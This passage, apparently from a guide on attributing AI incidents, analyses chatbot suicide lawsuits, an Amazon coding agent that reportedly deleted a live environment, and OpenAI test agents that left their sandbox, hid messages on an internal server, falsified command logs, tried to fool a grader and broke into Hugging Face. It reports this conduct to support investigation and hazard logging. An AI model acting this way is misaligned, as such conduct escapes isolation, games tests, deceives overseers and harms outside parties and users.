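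OpenAI's count has a similar weakness. A hundred referrals could mean that the chatbot responded well to a hundred disclosures, or that it gave a phone number and then continued the harmful discussion in the same reply. The count also lacks a denominator. If every referral answered one of the 377 flagged messages, a little over a quarter of those messages got one. Fortune (2025), summarising the family's allegations, reports that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, which is compatible with OpenAI's figure. Neither total records the order of events, so a referral in December counts the same as one in April.

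The evidence that would help is in individual turns:

| Point in the transcript | Evidence of user steering | Evidence of model initiative |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of suicide | He raises it | The chatbot raises it while he is describing sadness |
| Move from feelings to plans | He asks for information | The chatbot offers it unasked |
| After a referral to help | He dismisses it and presses on | The same reply returns to planning |
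| After a refusal | He gives a false purpose | The refusal suggests a purpose, or the next reply complies without one |
| When he thinks of telling somebody | He drops the idea himself | The reply discourages him |
| Edited or regenerated replies | He regenerates until one complies | The first version is already harmful |

One allegation in the complaint fits the fifth row. Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his intentions so that someone would stop him, and the chatbot asked him not to leave it out. If the full transcript bears this out, that exchange is stronger evidence of the chatbot's initiative than all 1,275 mentions, because Adam was moving towards help. OpenAI says the family quoted only selected excerpts, and has filed the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't code the conversation, and neither side's excerpts can substitute for the full transcripts.

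### What OpenAI's own rules required

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It shows which situations the company had foreseen. The complaint quotes three generations of the rules:

| Date | What the quoted rules say about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation |
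| February 2025 | Keep the supportive approach, but never encourage or enable self-harm; try to prevent imminent harm |

The February 2025 version, in force when Adam died, warns that the model might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions", and one of its examples is giving self-harm instructions. If the chatbot replied as the family alleges, it broke rules that OpenAI wrote for users who ask for such things. The same document told the model how to hold conversations about suicidal feelings, so it's hard to call those conversations an unintended use.

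The Raines' lawyers argue that the rules themselves were the problem. They say that the 2022 version required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, and that OpenAI dropped this requirement to keep people talking. The passage they reproduce covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Continuing to talk to a distressed person may also be kinder than a flat refusal, provided that the model steers them towards help. A bad rule needs rewriting, while a model that failed to follow a reasonable rule needs better training or a limit that the scaffolding enforces.

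Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o followed the rules poorly in longer exchanges. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time with single questions and 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The two figures come from different sets of tests, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. The lawyers quote OpenAI's statement about long conversations as an admission, but elsewhere in the complaint they call that explanation a distraction from the rule change.

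The lawyers link the rise in Adam's use after February 2025 to the new Model Spec, but publishing a document doesn't immediately change a model's weights, and a boy in a deepening crisis might well write more anyway. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that about the flattering update of 24 April 2025, which came out thirteen days after Adam died and so can't have contributed. Earlier versions may have flattered him too, but showing this would require testing them.

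### Whether a chatbot is a product

The type of legal claim affects which evidence counts. Under negligence, the family must show that OpenAI was careless. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test.

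Strict liability applies only if there is a product. The best-known ruling so far on this question came in May 2025 from a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI's companion chatbots. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by Bosman, Park and colleagues, explains that the ruling concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The commentary *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) makes the decision sound broader than it was. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and her ruling doesn't bind California's courts.

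Under that distinction, a claim about missing age checks, ignored flags or the memory feature is stronger than a claim about one cruel sentence. Evidence of model initiative may therefore not be enough by itself. The family would have a stronger case if it showed that a design choice produced the sentence, for example by replaying the conversation with the memory feature on and off.

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits or set a trial date, so it was still undecided whose account of Adam's conversations is right. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was appointed to run them together. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims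 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

The lawyers who asked for coordination told the court that the cases involved the same product "(and even version)". But OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, so two people who used it months apart may have been using different weights.

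Who steered a single conversation matters much less when a state sues over a company's marketing. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight attorneys general filed on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks.

### When the family alleges that the chatbot began it

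Some newer complaints allege outright that the model took the initiative. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his parents, says that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that left him without hope, and that he had no history of mental illness. These allegations are also unproven.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's chronology, in which the exchange was not entirely unprompted. Mathias was planning to read Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult, a cautious question unrelated to death. The family alleges that the chatbot then moved him towards nihilism over three months. He raised philosophy, so the investigator needs to find out who first introduced nihilism and who first connected it with his own life.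 On 30 March, by the family's account, he asked directly about ending his life. From then on, the complaint is mainly about a failure to act, since his parents say nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died.

Investigators could test the allegation that the model brought up death on its own by simulating a 15-year-old who asks about Stoicism and never mentions death, but they would need to test the right version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so a newer model presumably wrote the replies in March and April, and testing GPT-4o would provide little evidence about them.

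Other suits instead allege that the chatbot amplified a problem the user already had. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them. Because he concedes that he introduced the theme, his case depends on whether the company should have expected such users and what the replies added.

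### "That version has been discontinued"

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), she asked GPT-4o about reducing her dose, and it first recommended medical supervision. The complaint alleges that it then wrote her a plan for stopping, advised her to hide the change from her doctors and dismissed warning symptoms. Under the last section's coding, she raised the subject and the chatbot gave way, but if it suggested hiding the change without being asked, that counts as initiative. The allegations are unproven, and the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

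Her parents' lawyers also use the Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains their argument that the Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule users can't override, but gives its guidance against regulated medical advice lower authority. On this argument, OpenAI had decided in advance how far a user's insistence could move the model on each subject. A hard limit on all prescription advice would have drawbacks, because OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A narrower limit, on plans to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor, would have far fewer.

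OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. He added that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. That matters for future risk, since people who use ChatGPT now won't be using that model, but it doesn't bear on whether GPT-4o contributed to her death or whether OpenAI should have been offering it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-4o was still available to her the following January. If the newer models available that month would have kept insisting that she see a doctor, Pusateri's reply supports the family's argument that a safer design already existed.

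Outsiders can no longer run that comparison, so the family's lawyers should ask the court to order OpenAI to preserve the GPT-4o weights, the system prompt and her stored memories. They should then have an independent tester replay her January conversation on GPT-4o and on the GPT-5 model OpenAI offered at the time.

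## Checking an attribution made by an interested party

OpenAI responded to the Wan lawsuit by saying it has discontinued the model she used. That may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the model contributed to her death. Many explanations of AI incidents leave similar gaps. The company whose system failed usually writes the main account, because it holds the logs and weights, and it can make a true statement about one part while leaving out the others. An outsider should check whether the statement is true and also ask what else had to go wrong.

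| Explanation | What it spares the speaker | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Questions about permissions, warnings and the tool's own action | Command log; permissions in force; how often other users make the same error |
| Misuse | A duty to design for that kind of user | Full transcript; what the system had detected; the same messages run on other models |
| Rogue employee | Questions about who can change the system and why the model responded as it did | Change record with approvals; the same change tried on other models |
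| Misconfigured test | Doubts about the model outside tests | Test configuration; the model rerun in a corrected test; other models run in the faulty one |
| Old version | Comparison with safer versions available at the time | Preserved weights; release dates; both versions run on the same input |
| "Not the model" | Doubts about every other product that uses the model | A swap test |
| "The model did it" (deployers and claimants) | Questions about their own prompt, documents or messages | Every prompt revision; retrieved passages; the complete conversation |

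xAI gave the rogue-employee explanation for Grok in May 2025. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame for the problems with its programming assistant. It later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and only then named three faults of its own. The last account is the most credible because Anthropic had reason to avoid it and because it included dates that users could compare with their own complaints.

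### Amazon and its coding agent

In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their spending failed in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

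Both accounts can be true, because Amazon was describing the permissions and the newspaper's sources were describing what the agent did with them. If Kiro did delete the environment, the permissions and the agent's action were both causes, as in the Replit case. Amazon would then be right to cite "user error" but wrong to say "not AI".

Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that no person did. Amazon argues that a person could have caused the outage, but attribution depends on how likely that was. Suppose an engineer with those permissions would delete a live environment once in 100,000 repairs and the agent would do so once in 1,000 (both figures are invented). Amazon's statement would still be true, but using the agent would have made the outage a hundred times as likely. Amazon could measure the agent's rate by replaying the request in a copy of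 the environment. It could also count how many repairs its engineers had made with those permissions without deleting anything. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, with no compulsory review by a colleague until after the incidents.

The evidence against Amazon is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because the coverage largely repeats the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), draws on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The entry calls the agent's changes "unauthorized" and its autonomous actions "central". But PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a source who said the engineers had let the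 agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that they had allowed it to act.

The sources may have had interests too. According to Gizmodo, Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use Kiro when many would have preferred other companies' tools. The two sides also disagree about how many outages there were, which only Amazon's incident records could settle. The newspaper's sources described at least two, while Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon as calling the claim of a second one "entirely false".

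A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over failures in Amazon's online shop. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting it was written for. Whoever deleted it might have been correcting a mistake or hiding an embarrassing fact. An investigator should ask for the documents' revision history and speak to the person who made the edit.

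### Deployers, claimants and critics

Deployers gain from blaming the provider. The clinic's managers could truthfully tell a newspaper that restoring the provider's old model would prevent most of the harmful replies, without mentioning that restoring their own old prompt would prevent slightly more. The provider could just as truthfully mention only the prompt.

Critics can be right that something is wrong and still offer poor evidence for it. Nolan supports the claim that Claude's code had got worse partly with tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Differences of one or two points don't show a decline. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined defects,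 security issues and completion rates into one number.

Competitors also have an interest. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity. The memo encouraged the theory that Anthropic had degraded Claude to save money. Anthropic says it doesn't degrade its models on purpose. The memo is weak evidence either way, since its writer was competing for the same customers.

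### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

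OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. It adds that the test settings did not reflect OpenAI's products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype never meant for release. These points may all be accurate, and they would reassure ChatGPT customers. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part, with its cyber filters off. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, but that share can't be used to compare the two models without knowing how many agents of each OpenAI had launched.

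OpenAI also published facts it had reason to leave out. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Yet according to the report, the message board's existence was "not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Both can be true if the warning never reached those leaders, in which case the failure to pass it on belongs in the attribution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

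An outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI supplied free. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chains of thought and some 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

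| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to look up answers, though a mistaken idea of the grader kept many going | Mainly to find out how the grader worked |
| Did their reasoning recognise that this was out of bounds? | In some cases, and a few agents refused | Often, but it rarely changed what they did |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many tasks had no known solution | Yes, because many tasks were impossible |
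| Did training contribute? | Probably, because it rewarded similar cheating | Outside the agreed scope |
| Did staff miss warnings? | Yes, from late May | Outside the agreed scope |

### What the agents were trying to do

"Motive" here means the reasons in the agents' recorded reasoning. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In its August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a primary driver.

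Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes within hours of setting up the main message board, well before the break-in. But agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a grader would check how they had obtained each code. They looked for records of other test runs that might show how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

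Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited information about the grader as a reason and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier runs. Information about the grader was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model classified the reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. The order of events is better evidence, since agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them.

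The difference affects the fix. Removing published solutions from the internet would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool a grader, but removing the impossible tasks might have. An agent that tries to deceive a test is also more worrying than one that looks up an answer, because companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### What the independent investigators could not establish

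The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not replay the incident or test a different prompt, and based their findings on records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would call this grey-box access, which they say supports a probabilistic attribution and a partial reconstruction. OpenAI also cited intellectual property in removing some details of how the model had been trained and used, which are directly relevant to whether training contributed.

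The agents had developed ways to falsify the log of their own commands, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the week they studied.

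Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check.

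OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including one it had added itself about whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. A yes to that question would shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address the root causes, work that could take weeks or months.

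The investigators have interests too. They depend on AI companies for access and want such investigations to become normal, and they praised this one as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI could remove non-public information and commented on their tone, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They also worked largely from data and explanations that OpenAI had given them, so where the two reports agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between two separate inquiries.

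### When a faulty test and the model are both causes

The test clearly contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a previously unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others (93/198 divided by 7/700).

There is also good evidence against the model. On 8 May, in an unrelated training exercise, an agent that couldn't open the links it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into an internal server to get the material. OpenAI found that a training run that helped produce the research model rewarded this kind of probing, which became more common during the run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

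To apply the but-for test to both the evaluation and the model, OpenAI could run the same model on solvable tasks only, or let it report that a task is impossible, and then run other models on the original evaluation. OpenAI did test the effect of the surrounding system, and says the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Its summary doesn't name the model it tested or give the number of runs.

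OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitors for its review of the incident, using what it learned from the same events. If the current system includes those improvements, it should catch this incident, and a fairer test would use incidents that played no part in its design.

The information in an agent's input also matters. If a misconfigured test presents a real company as a practice target, and nothing in the input suggests otherwise, the agent has followed its instructions and most of the fault lies with the test. If the agent notes in its reasoning that the target is outside the test and attacks anyway, the model is a cause as well. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack fit the second case. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope,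 then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

Blaming a faulty test also offers limited reassurance, because ordinary users often set impossible tasks too. They send dead links, mention files they forgot to attach and ask for records that don't exist, and OpenAI can't prevent those requests by fixing ExploitGym.

### What European law asks for

Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. This limits the use of "user error" as an excuse. If a hospital's AI assistant wrongly recommends a daily dose of methotrexate, a doctor approves it and the patient is harmed, the system has still indirectly led to the harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such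 a link". The provider makes that judgment first, so a company convinced that its user was to blame may still decide it has nothing to report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to include a root-cause analysis when they report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A signatory that blames the user would therefore also have to account for its own safeguards. The code is voluntary, and the reports go to regulators, not the public. The EU's AI Act also largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it isn't clear that these duties would cover an attack by an unreleased model.

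The revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help with proof. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company can also ask the court for evidence from the claimant that it needs for its defence. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

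Suppose the clinic's patient sues the maker of the assistant in a European court. If the company won't produce the assembled input, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove, she may need to show only that a defect or its link to her injury is likely, and the court will then presume it. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with replays that use the version and settings from the day of the incident.

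Under the directive, a court can reduce what the maker owes the patient if her own carelessness contributed to the harm. But if another company's mistake contributed alongside the defect, the maker still owes her the full amount and has to recover the other company's share separately.

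## Recording the finding in the hazard log

The clinic's engineers have found that the patient got bad advice about ibuprofen because the provider's new model and the clinic's new prompt, revision 31, failed together. They have to record this in the hazard log in a form that will still help whoever changes the prompt or the model next year.

### From the incident to the evidence

The engineers link the incident to a hazard, which is a type of dangerous event, and link the hazard to its causes. For each cause they write a safety requirement, which is a testable statement of what the system must do, and name the control meant to meet it. They also cite evidence that each control works. Staff can follow these links in either direction. After an incident they can find the control that failed, and before deleting a line from the prompt they can find the hazards it was there to prevent.

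One hazard can have several causes, and one control can serve several hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence, which publishes its safety procedures on a website called ASEMS, expects project teams to record these links. ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022) also requires reports from the log to distinguish controls already in place from planned ones. Each control has its own owner, because different people make design changes and run training courses.

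DCB0129 is the English standard for makers of health software, and its companion, DCB0160, is for organisations that deploy it. The clinic built and runs its assistant, so both standards would be relevant. The headings below come from a hazard log on the NHS standards website, and the entry is invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number and name | H7, false reassurance about combining medicines |
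| Description | Assistant tells a patient that a medicine is safe with one she already takes, when it is not |
| Potential clinical impact | Kidney injury; loss of blood-pressure control |
| Possible causes | Four, listed separately below |
| Existing controls | Doctors warn patients about painkillers when they prescribe lisinopril |
| Unmodified risk rating | High likelihood, considerable harm |
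| Proposed mitigations | Listed below, one or more for each cause |
| Modified risk rating | Medium likelihood, considerable harm; provisional until the rate has fallen in live use |
| Actions and notes | Incident 112; new model, prompt revision 31, scaffolding release 4.2; revision 30 restored the same day |
| Owner of the residual risk | Clinical safety officer |
| Status | Open |

*Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, reports that organisations fill in the "existing controls" field of NHS England's template in very different ways. The official guidance describes existing controls as measures that are already in place and will remain, and teams take them into account when they rate the initial risk. Safehand objects that any new control becomes an existing one on the day it goes live. It would then lower the initial risk, although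 common sense says it should lower the residual risk. Safehand counts only what the clinical setting already provides, such as professional training and common practice, as existing controls and treats everything else as an additional control.

A clinic that read the guidance loosely could have listed the old model's tendency to refer patients to a pharmacist as an existing control. That would have lowered the initial risk rating, and nobody would have been responsible for checking that the new model also referred them. Under Safehand's convention, this tendency is an additional control, which needs an owner and evidence.

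The NHS headings also put all the causes in one cell. According to ASEMS's *Cassandra Guide*, the Ministry of Defence's hazard log software lets users choose, when they set up a project, whether to record causes separately. The clinic should record its four causes separately, because the engineers have established some more firmly than others.

| Cause | Confidence | Safety requirement | Control | Evidence |
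|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 31 lacks the line that sends questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist | High | Assistant refers every such question | Revision 30 (in place) | Replay on the new model: 20 harmful replies per 1,000 with revision 31, 2 with revision 30 |
| New model answers these questions directly unless told not to | High | Clinic adopts a model only after it passes the safety questions | Retest at each change of model (planned) | Replay with revision 31: 20 per 1,000 on the new model, 3 on the old one |
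| Staff could publish a prompt without testing it | High | No untested prompt goes live | Release tool blocks untested prompts (planned) | Release history of revision 31 |
| Prescription look-up failed | Undetermined | Assistant refers the patient whenever a look-up fails | Scaffolding adds the referral (in place) | Look-up record is missing; engineers have asked the pharmacy service for its outage times |

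The clinic can't repair the second cause because it belongs to the provider. Under ASEMS rules, when a hazard is another project's responsibility, the team passes the information on and records that it has done so.

### What a wrong attribution does to the log

If the engineers had blamed the look-up alone, they would have paid for a second pharmacy service as a backup, entered it as a new control and lowered the modified risk rating. Harmful replies would have stayed at 20 per 1,000. A company that retrains its model when a poisoned document is at fault makes the same kind of mistake.

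The next step would be to close the hazard. ASEMS advises teams to keep a hazard open until they have confirmed that every mitigation action is complete. That rule would not have helped here, because the backup service was already running, and completing the action doesn't show that the harm became rarer. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI agents, a test that measures only whether a safeguard blocked an event can't show whether the cause was repaired.

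With H7 closed, later incidents would probably enter the log as new hazards. Suppose 18 follow, all because of the missing pharmacist line. Seven concern painkillers, six antidepressants and five herbal remedies, and the staff open a hazard for each group. If the clinic's rule is to investigate any hazard with ten incidents, it investigates none of them. Each hazard's owner adds a warning to a different leaflet. If the staff had recorded causes separately, they could have seen all 18 incidents together under one cause linked to the three hazards.

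The false finding would then reach the clinical safety case, the formal argument that a product is safe enough to use. The analysis in the hazard log underpins that case, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The clinic's safety case would rely on the rule that the assistant refers the patient whenever a look-up fails. But if the scaffolding passes on a failed look-up as an empty list, the rule never takes effect. Engineers can check this by counting referrals. If 1% of look-ups fail, 100,000 replies should include about 1,000 of these referrals. If the logs contain none, the rule has never taken effect, and a month without incidents is no evidence that it works. The hazard log should therefore have a third status for controls, after "planned" and "in place", for those that staff have seen take effect.

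### How "user error" can hide a bad version

Misattribution can also hide a change between versions. These figures are invented:

| | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 400,000 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Version 2 | 200,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Both | 600,000 | 24 | 4 |

Suppose the staff file all 24 incidents under "user error" because each patient had forgotten to mention a medicine. That may be true in every case. But if the log has no version column, its readers see only 4 incidents per 100,000 conversations, attributed to user error, and can't see that the rate rose sixfold from version 1 to version 2. At version 1's rate, version 2 would have had 3 incidents instead of 18, so about 15 need another explanation. Patients presumably forgot to mention their medicines just as often with version 1, but it may have asked about them.

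The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Version 2 handled a third of the conversations, so if the versions were equally safe, it would account for about 8 of the 24 incidents. The chance of 18 or more would be about 1 in 28,000. Because there were so few incidents, the data are consistent with a new rate anywhere from about 2 to 18 times the old one. The comparison doesn't establish that the new weights caused the rise, since the prompt or the mix of questions may have changed at the same time, but engineers can use it to decide which swap test to run first.

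The pooled rate causes further errors. If the clinic's limit is 5 incidents per 100,000, the assistant passes with a pooled rate of 4, although version 2's rate is 9. If the engineers then cut version 2's rate to 4, anyone who uses the pooled rate as the baseline will conclude that the repair did nothing. And if the clinic moves all its traffic to version 2, the pooled rate will climb towards 9 although neither version has changed.

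In the version column, staff should enter the version that produced the reply, which may not be the one in use when the complaint arrives. Suppose 4 of version 1's 6 incidents are reported after the switch to version 2, and staff attribute them to that version. The incident rates become 0.5 and 11 per 100,000, and a sixfold rise looks like a 22-fold one.

### Rules for entering causes

The clinic could adopt these rules:

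1. Enter every part that passed the test for a cause, not only the one nearest the harm.
2. Grade each cause separately. "High" means that the engineers changed only that part on the version from the incident and the rate moved by more than the threshold they had set, or that a record made at the time establishes the cause directly. "Medium" means that they tested a rebuilt input or a nearby version. "Low" means that the cause fits the records but nobody has tested it.
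3. Use "undetermined" when the evidence can't settle whether a part contributed. Keep the entry open, and give it an owner, a next step and a date.
4. Put the dated model name, prompt revision, scaffolding release and settings on every incident and every piece of evidence.
5. Close a hazard only after its rate has fallen by an amount that someone wrote down before the repair.
6. Reopen the entry when a listed trigger occurs.
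7. Never delete an earlier attribution. Mark it as replaced, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who changed it.

Mui and colleagues include a similar field for configuration, which covers the release date, system prompt, template, settings and guardrails active at the time. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, suppliers' documents should let the organisation deploying a product make an informed assessment of the risk. A hospital can't make that assessment for version 2 with evidence gathered on version 1.

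For the fifth rule, the engineers need to know how many conversations to wait for. Suppose they repair version 2, which had 9 incidents per 100,000 conversations, and hope to return to version 1's rate of 1.5. They decide in advance to accept the repair if the next 100,000 conversations produce three incidents or fewer. A repair that did nothing would pass this test about 2% of the time, and one that fully restored the old rate would pass about 93% of the time. At the clinic's volume, the wait could last months, but a replay gives a provisional answer in a day, which the live count then confirms. The count has to come from the same source before and after the repair, because complaints can fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

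ASEMS gives a starting list of triggers for the sixth rule. Teams update the log when they identify a new hazard (including one created by a change to the design, procedures or operating environment), when a relevant incident occurs, and when they receive new information about an old incident. For the clinic, the triggers would be a new model, a notice that the provider is retiring a model, an edit to any prompt line that serves as a control, another harmful reply of the same kind, a shift in what patients ask, or a lost record that turns up, perhaps in a lawsuit.

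The seventh rule is to preserve the log's history. ASEMS says that teams should close hazards rather than delete them, and that only one administrator should be able to edit the log. It also warns that the log could be used in legal proceedings. Staff therefore have reason to avoid recording high confidence in a finding that their employer made a mistake, and a court has reason to look closely at any attribution changed soon after a complaint.

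### The cost of leaving causes open

Marking a cause as undetermined is honest, but a log with too many such entries is useless. Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of version 2's 18 incidents involved the missing pharmacist line. If the engineers confirm it in 9, rule it out in 5 and leave 4 undetermined, the share is between 50% and 72%, which is enough to justify restoring the line. If they confirm it in 3, rule it out in 1 and leave 14 undetermined, the share is between 17% and 94%, which is too wide a range for a manager to draw a conclusion from.

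Removing the category would be worse, because staff would still lack the evidence and would pick whichever heading was handy, such as "user error", which is usually available because every conversation has a user.

The clinic can also limit the number of open entries by spending investigators' time according to how serious the harm was or could have been, and leaving a minor incident at "low" after a quick look at the records. It can separate causes that nobody has tested yet from causes that nobody can test because the evidence is gone. More work won't resolve the second kind, but it is useful to count them by which record is missing. If nine of the 14 are undetermined because the look-up record was missing, the clinic should start keeping that record. Mui and colleagues likewise record a missing log or an unknown model version as a limitation of the review and, where relevant, as a weakness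 that needs its own corrective action.

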